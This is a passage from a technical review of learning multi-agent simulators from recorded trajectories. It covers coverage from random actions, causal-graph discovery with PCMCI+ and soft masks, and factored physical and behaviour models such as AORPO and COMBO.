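The best σ also depends on the test. With a larger Giveway dataset of 120,000 transitions, the adversarial error fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.99. But on test trajectories from near-optimal policies, the error was lowest when the training data had σ between 0.25 and 0.5. It rose steeply at 0.99, because data recorded at that setting contain almost no purposeful behaviour. Ghosh concludes that each simulator is most accurate in the states that its training policy visited.

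These results come from plots, but Ghosh also gives exact figures for a test that fixed one agent at its goal, placed the other at each reachable position in turn, and had both act at random. The table shows the results for the plain network, which received no causal graph, with full observation and the normal amount of data. An error of 1 means the prediction is off by about one standard deviation.

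| σ of the training data | Two-Door | Navigation | Giveway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.17 | 0.085 | 21.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 10.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 32.77 |

The error fell 24-fold in Two-Door and 17-fold in Navigation. In Giveway it was lowest at σ = 0.5 and highest at σ = 0.99, where it was 82 times as large inside the recess as outside. Ghosh attributes the poor predictions there to the rarity of give-way moves. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the σ = 0.01 data never entered the recess, yet the simulator trained on those data had a lower error inside it than outside. The test setup may also contribute, since it starts both agents from a standstill, which is unusual in the recordings.

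Ghosh presents the fall in adversarial error as confirmation of the bound. Between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.99, the bound's first term shrinks tenfold, so its square shrinks about a hundredfold, which is close to the largest improvement in Navigation. I don't think this agreement means much. If two agents flipped separate coins, the corrected term would shrink by a factor of 99 and its square by almost 10,000. The bound also assumes a finite set of states and a simulator that returns probability distributions over them, and Navigation has neither. An upper limit that falls as σ rises is also compatible with many rates of improvement.

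### What near-random data already cover

The policy tests were much harder for simulators trained on expert data than for those trained on near-random data. The random test policy, with σ = 0.9, is nearly the same as the training policy with σ = 0.99. The biased-optimal test policy has the same σ as one of the training sets. An agent moving at random may well visit even the adversarial starting positions. Most of these tests therefore involve familiar situations for a simulator trained at σ = 0.99, while one trained at σ = 0.01 has to extrapolate.

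This makes the results good evidence that coverage matters, but weaker evidence that hidden intent caused the errors at low σ. Raising σ weakens the influence of intent and widens coverage at the same time, so the experiments can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test, which Ghosh did not run, would compare two logs with the same states and joint actions in the same proportions, one from agents with a hidden shared plan and one from agents whose actions were drawn at random in those proportions. If both logs include the full state and every action, the causal model predicts that a joint-action simulator will do equally well on both.

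Another experiment varied the number of agents in Navigation from two to four, with σ at 0, 0.25 or 0.5. In the adversarial test, half the agents moved north-east and the others followed the expert. When the state included each agent's lidar readings (12 distance measurements to nearby objects), the simulators recovered little of the predictable variation, and training with random actions improved their scores only two- or threefold. Without the lidar readings, the best simulators' scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.001, and those trained with σ = 0.5 scored up to ten times better than those trained without random actions.

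The errors stayed low as agents were added, even though coverage shrinks as σⁿ. The training data grew, from about 13,000 transitions for two agents to 74,000 for four, but the more important reason is that agents in an open arena rarely affect one another unless they are about to collide. A network can therefore learn how one agent responds to a force from examples in which the others act in many different ways, without seeing every joint action. The door is harder to learn because the effect of one agent's push depends on the other's.

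### Tests with other layouts

Random actions change what the agents do but not the layout around them. Ghosh tested whether the benefit extends to new layouts by running the trained simulators on seven altered ones without retraining. The score is a simulator's error on the new layout divided by its error on the old one, so a score of 1 means the error is the same on both.

Three of the layouts rotate, mirror or stretch the Two-Door room. The median ratio on these rose from 1.9 at σ = 0.01 to 5.3 at σ = 0.99, and the ratio got worse in 93% of 96 paired comparisons. A fourth layout, Wrap, keeps the room but changes a rule so that an agent that steps into a wall reappears on the opposite side. Its ratio stayed at about 1.0 for every σ. Ghosh infers that unfamiliar coordinates cause the large ratios, and that random actions help a simulator learn the dynamics within one layout but not extrapolate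 to others.

The rise in the median ratio from 1.9 to 5.3 is hard to interpret, because the ratio increases both when the simulator gets worse on the new layout and when it gets better on the old one. For the plain network, the error on the old layout fell from 1.17 to 0.048. Multiplying these errors by the median ratios suggests that the error on the new layouts fell from about 2.2 to about 0.25, which would be a ninefold improvement. This estimate is rough, because the medians cover several network designs and conditions. The average ratios are much less favourable, since a few very bad cases can dominate them. At σ = 0.99, the average was 30 for the plain network and 61 for Ghosh's main design, which implies errors of about 1.4 and about 3 on the new layouts. The ratios do establish that most of the improvement on the old layout didn't carry over. It remains unclear whether random actions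 increase or reduce a simulator's absolute error on a new layout.

The result for Wrap is also weaker than it looks. A simulator trained only in a room with solid walls has no data on agents passing through them, so it should be wrong whenever an agent now steps into one. But such steps are rare. In a room of four by four cells, an agent with a random position and direction faces a wall a quarter of the time, and only one of its seven possible actions moves it forward, so fewer than 4% of its actions would have a new effect. The ratio can therefore be near 1 even if the simulator gets all of these transitions wrong.

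The Easy Giveway layout gave the opposite of the headline result. It makes the recess five times as wide, which lets agents reach positions that didn't exist before. At σ = 0.01, the plain network's median error in the new positions was 75 times its error in the old ones (991 against 13). At σ = 0.5 the two errors were about equal, and at σ = 0.99 the error in the new positions was two to three times as large. Random actions helped with unfamiliar coordinates in this layout, probably because agents that acted more randomly had at least entered the original recess, so the new positions were close to ones in the data.

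### Uncertainty and memory

Ghosh notes that users can't tell from a simulator alone whether it can handle a new setting. To look for a warning sign of unfamiliar situations, Ghosh froze each simulator and trained a second network to model the distribution of the simulator's errors. Sampling from this network gives a spread of possible values for each state variable, such as an agent's position or whether a door is open. Ghosh compared the spreads for one familiar and one unfamiliar transition in each environment.

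The spread grew for only a minority of variables. In the median case, it increased by more than half for 20% of the variables with the plain network and for 14% with Ghosh's main design. In Two-Door, the increases were mostly in the variables that the unfamiliar transition affected, namely the doors' states and the agents' positions and directions. An engineer could use a pattern like this to tell which part of a prediction to distrust. For Ghosh's main design, the average increase shrank with more random training data, from 3.1-fold at σ = 0.01 to none at σ = 0.99.

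Ghosh calls these uncertainty estimates calibrated, but comparing spreads doesn't check whether they match the size of the actual errors, which is what calibration means. A narrow spread in an unfamiliar situation could accompany either an accurate prediction or a wrong one. One pair of transitions per environment is also a small sample. When Ghosh added noise to the Giveway observations, the spread was already wide for the familiar transition and was no different for the unfamiliar one, so it no longer indicated which transition was unfamiliar.

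Memory had a more localised effect. Ghosh compared the main design with a recurrent version, which carries information forward from earlier steps, but measured only velocity prediction errors in Giveway. The two versions did about equally well in the straight part of the corridor, where agents had moved fastest during training. In the recess, where agents mostly wait, the recurrent version's error was 3.5 times smaller at σ = 0.5 and 18 times smaller at σ = 0.99.

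The proposed explanation is that a single frame can't show whether a stationary agent is about to move. This is puzzling because the simulator also receives the force that each agent applies. If the next velocity depends only on the current state and the joint action, as the causal model assumes, earlier frames add no information. The recurrent network may simply have fit these slow movements better. The benefit was also narrow. In the test that placed an agent at every position, the recurrent version had the highest Giveway error of all at σ = 0.99. In Navigation with two to four agents, it did little better than a baseline that predicts the average next state.

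### The cost of random actions

Random actions can disrupt the behaviour an engineer wants to record. Suppose two agents must coordinate for ten steps, and at each step each agent independently acts at random with probability σ. The chance that neither agent ever acts at random is (1 − σ)^20, which is 12% at σ = 0.1 and about one in a million at σ = 0.5. The chance of success is a little higher because some random actions happen to match the plan, but long stretches of cooperation quickly become rare as σ increases.

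Ghosh's records of the rewards earned during data collection show part of this drawback, although their σ labels seem to be in reverse order. As printed, they show the Two-Door agents doing best when 99% of their actions were random. With the labels reversed, the agents' average reward fell from 0.90 when almost no actions were random to 0.11 when almost all were, and the average episode lengthened from about 50 steps to 244. The prediction results don't seem to have the same mistake, since models trained on near-random data did best on random tests in Two-Door and Navigation, as one would expect from the data's coverage.

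Ghosh finds the damage to cooperation most visible in Giveway, but a moderate amount of randomness seems to have helped there. The average reward was negative at both extremes and positive only at σ = 0.5, a setting that stays the same if the labels are reversed. Noise can free agents that would otherwise block each other indefinitely, so the most expert-like recordings aren't always the most cooperative.

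On real equipment, a random action can also cause an accident. Ghosh advises against uniform random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer, and treats reducing the number of random actions as a matter of both safety and efficiency. Nobody can raise σ in existing recordings, such as years of driving logs.

Some methods for training policies avoid disturbing the expert. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) has the expert give clean demonstrations, works out the noise offline and in a simulator, and then generates paths that return to the expert's trajectory. *Beyond Validation Loss* learns which observations and actions go together in the demonstrations and generates new pairs without collecting more data. Neither solves the problem of missing physical data. Adding an invented case in which Robot 1 pushes alone requires already knowing how the door responds, which is what the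 simulator is supposed to learn.

Ghosh proposes still departing from the expert at random times, but choosing the action expected to give the simulator the most information instead of a random action. Calculating the expected information exactly takes too much computation for a neural network, so Ghosh suggests two substitutes and leaves both for future work. One is to choose the action whose predicted outcome has the highest variance. The other is to train several simulators on the same data and choose the action for which their predictions differ most.

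Disagreement between simulators looks like a better guide than variance to what the robots should try next. If a worn latch opened at random half the time, the outcome would have high variance no matter how often the robots tried it, and a rule based on variance could keep the robots returning to it. Simulators trained on enough attempts would all predict a probability of one half, so their disagreement would disappear.

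The door example suggests that targeting missing cases could reduce the number of attempts needed. At σ = 0.1, getting 100 solo pushes by each robot takes about 2,100 attempts. An engineer who knows that those cases are missing and controls both robots can stage them in 200 attempts.

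## Whether the simulator needs an explicit causal graph

A joint-action model can use any of its inputs for any of its predictions. An engineer can restrict it with a causal graph that lists, for each part of the next state, the variables that directly influence it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why this is useful with a driving simulator trained on rainy days. The recorded drivers slow down while their wipers are on, so the simulator predicts that switching on the wipers slows the car. If the graph has no arrow from the wipers to the speed, the simulator can't use the wipers to predict the speed.

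In a small game, an engineer can read the graph off the source code. Elsewhere an algorithm has to infer it from recordings.

### Finding a graph in recorded trajectories

Most such algorithms test for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. In the earlier example, the snow and the missed meeting are independent once we know how late the train was, which is a reason to leave out an arrow between them.

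Ghosh uses PCMCI+, a three-stage algorithm for time series that Runge (2020) introduced in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*.

1. For each variable, list every variable at earlier time steps, up to a maximum lag, as a possible cause. Test each candidate on its own, then given the strongest other candidate, then given the two strongest, and so on. Remove candidates that turn out to be independent of the variable.
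2. Add a possible link between every two variables at the same time step. Test all the links again, now holding fixed the earlier causes found for both variables, together with various sets of same-time neighbours.
3. Give each link a direction. Earlier variables cause later ones. For same-time links the algorithm applies logical rules, which can leave some directions open.

The second stage holds the past of both variables fixed because most quantities change slowly. If two unrelated cars happen to speed up over the same few seconds, a simple test would find their speeds related at every step. Accounting for each car's own recent speed removes most of that correlation.

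Runge proves that PCMCI+ finds the correct links if its tests make no errors and several assumptions hold. One assumption is that no hidden variable causes two recorded ones. Another is adjacency faithfulness, which means that two directly linked variables stay dependent whatever other variables the test holds fixed.

Well-coordinated agents can violate adjacency faithfulness. If the two robots at the door follow their shared plan perfectly, they always push together or wait together, and Robot 1's push predicts the door opening well. But Robot 1's action adds no information once we know what Robot 2 did, so the algorithm removes it from the list of causes. It removes Robot 2's push for the same reason, and the finished graph has no arrow from either robot to the door. The algorithm keeps both arrows when it runs on the log with σ = 0.2, which includes solo pushes.

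### Removing the same-time links

Ghosh accepts that a hidden plan violates the assumption of no hidden common causes, and adds two assumptions to compensate. Every physical effect is assumed to take at least one time step. Intent is assumed to coordinate the agents' actions only within a time step, and to affect the next state only through those actions. Links within a time step must then come from intent, so Ghosh deletes them all and treats the remaining links as physics.

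If the first assumption is false, the deletion can remove real physics. Suppose a push releases a latch and the released latch lets the door open, both within one time step. PCMCI+ would find a link from the push to the latch at the next step and a same-time link from the latch to the door. It would find no direct link from the push to the door, since the push adds no information about the door once we know the state of the latch. Deleting the same-time link would then disconnect the door from the push. This is a realistic possibility, because Runge developed the search for same-time links specifically for recordings too coarse to show the delay between cause and effect.

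The second assumption is false if a plan lasts for several steps. Robot 1's push at one step then predicts Robot 2's push at the next, and the algorithm may draw an arrow between them. Such an arrow matters little to a joint-action model, because the model receives the actions as inputs and doesn't have to predict them.

A hidden cause does more damage if it acts on the state through something missing from the log. In the earlier example of a third robot out of the camera's view, only that robot's push moves the door, but the two visible robots follow the same plan. They push one step before the door opens, so the false links from their pushes to the door are lagged, and the deletion doesn't remove them. Ghosh offers a proof that hidden intent can't make the algorithm drop a true lagged link, but that would not rule out false ones. The proof also assumes that a true cause never becomes independent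 of its effect when the test holds other variables fixed, and this assumption fails for the perfectly coordinated robots.

Ghosh's settings fix both the minimum and the maximum lag at one step, so the search never considers same-time links. Nothing at the same time step can then displace the link from the push to the door, which avoids the problem with the latch but means the experiments don't test the deletion.

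The survey *Causality for Earth Science* (2024) describes another algorithm, LPCMCI, as a variant for data with hidden confounders. Ghosh rejects it because it marks some links as ambiguous, and a neural network needs a definite answer about each input. That objection is weaker than it looks, since Ghosh's own method gives each input a weight between 0 and 1 rather than a definite answer, and an ambiguous link could have a weight of one half.

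### From the graph to the network

The weights come from the independence tests. Each test returns a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a dependence at least as strong as the observed one if the two variables were really independent. With a significance threshold α and a setting κ that controls how sharp the cut-off is, the weight for a link with p-value p is

Γ = 1 / (1 + e^(−ψ/κ)), where ψ = log(α/p).

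For κ = 1, this simplifies to Γ = α/(α + p). With the main experiments' threshold of α = 0.005, a p-value of 0.00005 gives a weight of 0.99, a p-value of 0.005 gives 0.5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives 0.01. The network receives each input multiplied by its weight. Ghosh calls this a soft mask, in contrast to a hard mask, whose weights are all 0 or 1.

A soft mask discourages the network from using an input but doesn't prevent it. If the mask multiplies Robot 2's action by 0.01, training can make the weight on that input 100 times larger and restore the original signal. Ghosh regards this as an advantage because the network can recover from mistakes in the graph. But Ghosh also claims elsewhere in the paper that the mask guarantees that each prediction depends only on its true causes, and a soft mask doesn't guarantee this.

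A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a link, not the size of the effect. With 300,000 transitions, a trivial dependence or a false link from an unrecorded cause can have a tiny p-value and a weight near 1. The mask also has an entry for every pair of input and output, but the formula for the network multiplies it by a single list of inputs, and Ghosh doesn't explain how this multiplication works. If one network makes all the predictions from one masked list, an input that matters for any output is available for all of them.

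### A graph for a single agent

FOCUS, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses a hard mask and gives each output its own set of inputs. It tests whether each variable at one step is independent of each variable at the next, given the other variables at the earlier step. It never conditions on other variables at the later step, because two independent causes of an event become related once we know that the event happened. For example, if we know a car has stopped, learning that its brakes were off makes it more likely that it ran out of fuel.

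This rule and the choice of test greatly affected accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report that FOCUS classified 99.3% of the possible links correctly from a million samples of a simulated toy car whose true graph they had designed. Holding all the other variables fixed, including those at the later step, reduced this to 65%. Replacing their test, which can detect relations of any shape, with one for linear relations reduced it to 62%. The 62% result is a reason for caution about Ghosh's two continuous tasks, where the search used a form of partial correlation, which is designed for linear relations.

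Policies trained in the resulting simulators were usually better than those from MOPO, a standard method that uses an unrestricted simulator. On a pendulum-balancing task, the average return was 24.9 with FOCUS and 2.5 with MOPO when the recordings came from one mediocre policy. With the most varied recordings, the returns were 49.2 and 43.4. The graph therefore helped most when it was hardest to tell real causes from misleading ones using the data. But it couldn't always make up for poor data, since both methods failed on the toy car with recordings from a single policy.

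Zhu and colleagues also explain the benefit mathematically for linear models. If the wipers are always on when the driver brakes, a model can attribute the slowing to the brake and the wipers in any proportion and fit the recordings equally well. Their bound on the error in predicted returns therefore has a term that grows with the share of misleading inputs and vanishes when the graph excludes them all. The bound's other main term, which Xu and colleagues derived, accounts for a change of policy, and no graph reduces it. The theory assumes the true graph is known, so it doesn't cover errors in finding it.

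Ghosh criticises FOCUS for assuming no hidden common causes, but PCMCI+ makes the same assumption, so the real difference is the two extra assumptions about intent. Ghosh's experiments include a baseline called FOCUS, but the paper describes it inconsistently. In an appendix, it has a hard mask from an older algorithm and trains only on expert data, while in the main text it has the same soft mask as the other masked models. Neither version uses the kernel-based tests that gave the original much of its accuracy, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

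### What the graph added in Ghosh's experiments

Random actions made the recovered graphs more accurate. In almost every combination of task, algorithm and error measure, the distance between the recovered graph and the true one fell as σ rose, including with teams of three and four agents. In noughts and crosses, 100 games with a quarter of the moves made at random were enough for PCMCI to recover a graph close to the true one.

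Part of this improvement may come from how errors are counted. Ghosh's true graphs have no arrows into the agents' actions, because the simulator receives actions from outside. But experts choose their actions according to the state, so a search that treats actions like any other variable will find arrows from states to later actions. These arrows describe the policy correctly but count as errors because the true graphs omit them. They disappear as the actions become random, even if the algorithm learns nothing more about the physics.

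Models with better graphs also made better predictions, but the proportion of random actions, σ, confounded this relationship. Raising σ improved the graphs and, separately, gave the networks more varied data. Across 1,240 trained models, the rank correlation between graph error and prediction error on the adversarial test was 0.62, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. The correlation vanished when Ghosh compared models trained at the same σ. Consistent with this, the plain network without a graph predicted about as well as the masked one when both had the same data.

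The comparison with the plain network is the stronger evidence. At a fixed σ, the recovered graphs differ between runs mainly by chance, and if they are all about equally good, their small differences can hardly correlate with anything. The measure of graph error is also a problem. It compares the eigenvalues of the two graphs' adjacency matrices, which have a 1 for every arrow and a 0 elsewhere. If no arrow leads into an action, the arrows from actions to the next state don't affect the eigenvalues.

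The door example shows how misleading this can be. The true graph has an arrow from each robot's push to the door, and one from the door's current position to its next position. The table compares two incorrect versions of this graph.

| Recovered graph | Wrong arrows | Distance between eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Both pushes missing | 2 | 0 |
| Both pushes present, with an extra arrow from the door to Robot 1's next action | 1 | 0.87 |

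The first graph is useless for predicting the effect of a push but gets a perfect score. The second contains all the physics and one of Robot 1's habits. This calculation assumes that Ghosh used the directed matrix as it stands, which the paper doesn't make entirely clear. If so, the correlation of 0.62 and its disappearance are weak evidence about whether getting the effects of actions right helps.

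Ghosh also tested the mask by corrupting it, which is an intervention on the graph and so avoids the confounding by σ. Corruption increased the error in all six groups of environments, to a median of 1.16 times the original in the least affected group and 17.9 times in the most affected. The damage was worst for models trained on nearly random data, probably because they had learned to use all the relevant inputs, so suppressing one did more harm. A bad graph can make a simulator much worse. It is also worse than no graph, since the plain network did about as well as the one with an intact mask.

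The mask clearly helped in one case, the stretched Two-Door layout with partial observation, where the masked network's error was 0.53 times that of the plain network. Two other masked designs had 0.76 and 0.80 times the plain network's error. This may be because a plain network can use an irrelevant coordinate as a substitute for something the agent can't see. Stretching the room changes what that coordinate indicates, which harms the plain network more than a network whose mask suppresses it. Rotating the room changes the relevant coordinates too, so a mask would be less useful.

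I say "possible" because this was one favourable case among many, and Ghosh treats it as a local exception. On the three layouts that rearrange the room, both the masked and the plain network transferred less well as σ rose. An engineer who expects new layouts therefore has some reason to try a mask but not to rely on it.

### Why robust agents must have causal information

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. This theorem may seem to conflict with the results above.

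The theorem concerns an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables. An intervention either applies a fixed function to a variable's value, such as setting it to a constant or adding a fixed amount, or is a random choice among such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

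There are two main conditions. First, the decision must not influence the environmental variables that determine the utility. Predicting the weather satisfies this condition, but steering a car does not. Second, the best policy must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about it.

For almost all decision tasks that meet these conditions, knowing the best policy for every such change is enough to work out the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment in which a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

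The proof works by finding the changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. The door can illustrate the idea. Suppose that an agent bets on whether the door will open and wins 1 if it is right. The bet doesn't affect the door. An experimenter who doesn't know how the door works wants to learn x, the probability that it opens when both robots push. The experimenter announces that, with probability q, both robots will have to push, and that otherwise a bolt will hold the door shut. The door then opens with probability q·x. A perfect agent bets on "open" when this exceeds one half, so it switches at

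q = 1/(2x).

If the agent switches at q = 0.556, the experimenter can infer that x = 0.9. A similar test, in which Robot 1 pushes and Robot 2 waits, replaces the bolt with a wedge that holds the door open, and gives 0.1. The two values differ, so Robot 2's action affects the door when Robot 1 pushes, which means there is an arrow from Robot 2 to the door. The experimenter learns this from the agent's bets, without looking inside the agent or watching the door.

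An imperfect agent reveals the same information less precisely. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch when the probability of an open door is anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. The experimenter's estimate of x then lies between 0.82 and 1. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regrets, the possible error grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find policies with low regret.

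The condition that decisions do not affect the environment excludes most uses of a simulator, because a robot or driver acts in order to change the environment. At NeurIPS 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to decisions that do affect the environment and to settings with several agents.

### Causal information without a graph

The theorem requires information but does not require it to be stored in a particular way. In the example, the experimenter reconstructed the graph from the agent's choices. The argument does not imply that the agent contained a diagram or a mask, or that its designer supplied one.

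A joint-action model can hold causal information in the same way. Suppose a plain network has learned the door's four probabilities correctly. When Robot 1 pushes, changing Robot 2's action from pushing to waiting lowers the network's prediction from 0.9 to 0.1. The arrow from Robot 2 to the door is implicit in these predictions, and its direction follows from the push coming before the door moves. If the inputs include the full state and everyone's action, a network that predicts correctly for every combination of them already contains the causal graph of the physical dynamics, so adding an explicit graph would not improve its predictions.

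This explains how Ghosh's plain network could match the masked one. Both received every agent's action, and random actions gave both the combinations they needed to learn what each action does. It also explains why a mask can't fix a simulator trained on perfectly coordinated robots. The algorithm that finds the graph uses the same log as the network, and the log contains no solo pushes. Richens and Everitt make a related point about prediction tasks, where even unlimited data on how two variables occur together generally isn't enough to determine which one causes the other.

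The theorem also requires more robustness than a simulator needs when only the other agents change. The theorem's agent must handle interventions on every variable that matters to the utility, including interventions that override the physics, such as one on the door's bolt. New software for Robot 2 does not change the physical dynamics.

An explicit graph is most useful when it adds knowledge that the log lacks. If ten robots work in pairs at five doors, and each robot can push or wait, there are 1,024 joint actions. With separate coins and σ = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum probability of each is about one in ten trillion. If an engineer knows that each door responds only to its own pair, the simulator needs only four combinations per door, each with a guaranteed minimum probability of 1 in 400. A network without the graph might discover this independence, as the networks in Navigation apparently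 did, but the engineer can simply check which robots can reach which door.

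## Predicting the other agents once the physics is known

A correct joint-action model gives the probability that the door opens if both robots push, but it doesn't predict whether Robot 2 will push. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that physical simulators in general can predict how a system will change under given actions, but struggle to predict which actions intelligent agents will choose. A planner that controls only one agent therefore needs a second model, called a behaviour model below, to predict what the others will do. Zhu notes that a policy can itself be treated as such a model, an "action model".

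### A simulator in two parts

A factored simulator combines a physical model, T̂, with a behaviour model, π̂. A program simulates one possible future for agent i's plan as follows.

1. Choose a policy for the other agents, either by assumption or by inferring it from their actions so far.
2. Take agent i's next action from the plan. Draw the others' actions from π̂, given the chosen policy, the current state and the history.
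3. Give the state and the joint action to T̂, and draw the next state.
4. Add the actions and the new state to the history, and return to step 2 until the rollout is long enough.

Averaging the rewards over many such rollouts estimates the plan's value. If a partner changes, the engineer replaces π̂ and keeps T̂, because a deviation does not change the physical dynamics. Zhang, Ma and colleagues want physical and social predictions to influence each other. The loop above does this without a combined network, since predicted actions change the state and the new state changes the next predicted actions.

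The error in a single step is at most ε_m + ε_b. Here ε_m is the physical model's average error over the joint actions that the agents really take, and ε_b is the distance between the predicted and the real behaviour, both as total variation distances. Suppose that Robot 2's new software makes it push 10% of the time, but π̂ predicts 30%. Suppose also that T̂ gives 0.85 instead of 0.9 for a joint push. When Robot 1 pushes, the simulator predicts that the door will open with probability

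0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.325,

but the true probability is 0.18. With the right behaviour model, the physical error would change the prediction by only 0.005, because joint pushes are rare. Nearly all of the error comes from π̂.

The two kinds of error can make each other worse in longer rollouts. If π̂ predicts the wrong action, the rollout can reach a state for which T̂ had little training data, and π̂ must then predict what the agents would do in a situation they may never have faced.

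The physical model is useful even when Robot 2's behaviour is unknown. If Robot 2 pushes with probability p, the door opens with probability 0.1 + 0.8p when Robot 1 pushes. If an open door is worth 1 and a push carries a penalty of 0.2, pushing is better than waiting when p is above 0.25. An engineer can often judge whether a partner will help at least a quarter of the time without a precise estimate of p. A one-agent model can't provide this threshold because it has one old value of p built into its predictions.

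### Inferring a partner's policy

If the engineer has a copy of Robot 2's new software, the program can run it. Otherwise the program has to infer the policy from what Robot 2 does. Suppose Robot 2 runs either the old software, which pushes 80% of the time, or the new software, which pushes 10% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. Bayes' rule gives the following predictions if Robot 2 keeps waiting.

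| Times Robot 2 has waited | Probability of the new software | Predicted probability that Robot 1's push opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

Three observations bring the prediction close to the correct 0.18, without any new data on the door. Only Robot 2's actions count as evidence, because counting the planner's own choices would bring back the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

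The program should choose one policy at the start of each rollout and keep it. Drawing a new policy at every step gives the right average for the first step but the wrong distribution over longer periods. If Robot 1 pushes ten times before anyone has observed Robot 2, the door has a 0.07 probability of still being closed afterwards. Redrawing the policy at every step gives 0.002, because it almost rules out a long run with an unhelpful partner.

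A similar problem arises when the other agents coordinate. Suppose a door needs pushes from Robots 2 and 3, which follow the shared plan from the identification example. Each pushes half the time, but they push together 41% of the time. A program that predicts each robot separately would predict that they push together only 25% of the time and that the door opens with probability 0.30 instead of 0.43. Sampling the plan first, and then each robot's action given the plan, fixes this. Intent is therefore useful in the behaviour model, although the physical model doesn't need it.

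The inference also depends on the list of candidate policies. If Robot 2 runs an unlisted policy that pushes 40% of the time, enough observations will make the new software look almost certain, because its pushing rate fits the data better than the old software's. The predicted probability will then settle near 0.18, although the true value is 0.42. The program should therefore also check whether its best candidate predicts the partner's actions well.

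### Learning models of the other agents

In *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a factored simulator for agents that learn together. In their method, AORPO, each agent uses data on states and everyone's actions to train a physical model, which predicts the next state, and a separate model of every other agent, which gives a probability distribution over that agent's next action. They call the other agents opponents, even if they are teammates.

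Their analysis covers rollouts that start from a recorded state and continue for k steps. With one correction, the bound on the error in the predicted return is

2·Rmax/(1 − γ) · [k·ε_m + (k + 1)·Σ ε_j + γ^(k+1) · δ · (1 + 1/(1 − γ))].

Here ε_m is the physical model's error, ε_j is the error of the model of agent j, and δ is the sum of how far each agent's policy has moved since data collection. The correction is the factor 1/(1 − γ) at the front. The paper's version, which lacks this factor, would be right if returns were multiplied by 1 − γ, but the paper defines them without that scaling. A companion bound for full rollouts has the same problem. In Lobel and Parr's two-state example, it would allow an error of at most about 2 Rmax, but the real error is about 50 Rmax.

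The correction doesn't affect the comparison between the terms in the square brackets. If rollouts last five steps, the physical error is 0.01 and the models of three other agents each have an error of 0.05, then the physical term is 0.05 and the opponent term is 0.9. The errors of the opponent models add up, so predicting behaviour can become the main difficulty as the number of agents grows.

AORPO responds by using accurate opponent models for longer than inaccurate ones. Agent j's model supplies actions for

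n_j = k × (smallest opponent error) / ε_j

steps, rounded down. With ten-step rollouts and errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25, the three models supply actions for ten, five and two steps. After that, the program sends each simulated state to the real agent, which returns the action it would take there. This requires agents that can respond to imaginary situations, as software in training can but a passing driver can't.

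In three cooperative tasks with two or three agents, AORPO needed fewer interactions than methods without a simulator to reach about the same rewards. Mixing predicted and real responses also gave lower rollout errors than using predicted responses throughout. The models predicted the same agents they had been learning from, and AORPO kept retraining the models as those agents improved. The results support factored simulators for partners who change gradually, but the experiments didn't test unfamiliar partners.

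### Changing one part at a time

*COMBO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that change the physical and behaviour models separately. Two to four agents cook or solve puzzles in a simulated 3D room, and each sees only part of it. A program estimates a top-down picture of the room from an agent's camera views. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, predicts the other agents' actions from recent pictures and the goal. A video model then generates what happens next from the current picture and all the agents' actions. The planner compares several actions, looks a few steps ahead and plans again after every real step.

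The table shows success rates with two types of partner, over 20 episodes each.

| | Puzzles, partner 1 | Puzzles, partner 2 | Cooking, partner 1 | Cooking, partner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Without predictions of the others' actions | 65% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

Replacing COMBO's video model with one designed for robotics had a different effect. The replacement generated the results of joint actions correctly in only 20% of the puzzle samples and 25% of the cooking samples, compared with 75% and 100% for the original. The system still succeeded in 80% of puzzle episodes and 90% of cooking episodes, but successful episodes took 60–70% more steps. Both models therefore matter, although the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain with 10 or 20 episodes per figure.

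The comparison doesn't distinguish between partners whose behaviour the action predictor had learned and partners who were new to it. There was also little room for improvement with these two partners, because a planner given the true state and the partners' policies needed 15 to 16 steps to finish the puzzles, and COMBO needed about 17. COMBO also finished every puzzle episode with two or three agents after training on data from four, but that doesn't show how well it works with unfamiliar partners.

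### How old habits can return through the physical model

A factored simulator works as intended only if T̂ doesn't contain the other agents' old habits. That is harder to ensure when a model avoids learning every joint action separately. COMBO's video model starts from predictions that each depend on one agent's action, and combines them by multiplication:

P(s′ | a1, a2) ∝ P(s′) · [P(s′ | a1) / P(s′)] · [P(s′ | a2) / P(s′)].

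The formula is exact if the two actions are independent once the next state is known. This is plausible when each agent moves its own objects, but not at the door. If each robot pushed independently half the time in the recordings, the formula gives a joint push a 0.70 chance of opening the door instead of 0.9, and a solo push 0.21 instead of 0.1. The prediction is supposed to describe only the physics, but it also depends on how often Robot 2 pushed in the recordings. If Robot 2 had pushed 80% of the time, the formula would have given a joint push a 0.80 chance.

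COMBO reduces this problem by training the combined model further on examples of joint actions. Its tasks may also suit the formula, because the first stage of training focuses on the part of the image each agent can reach.

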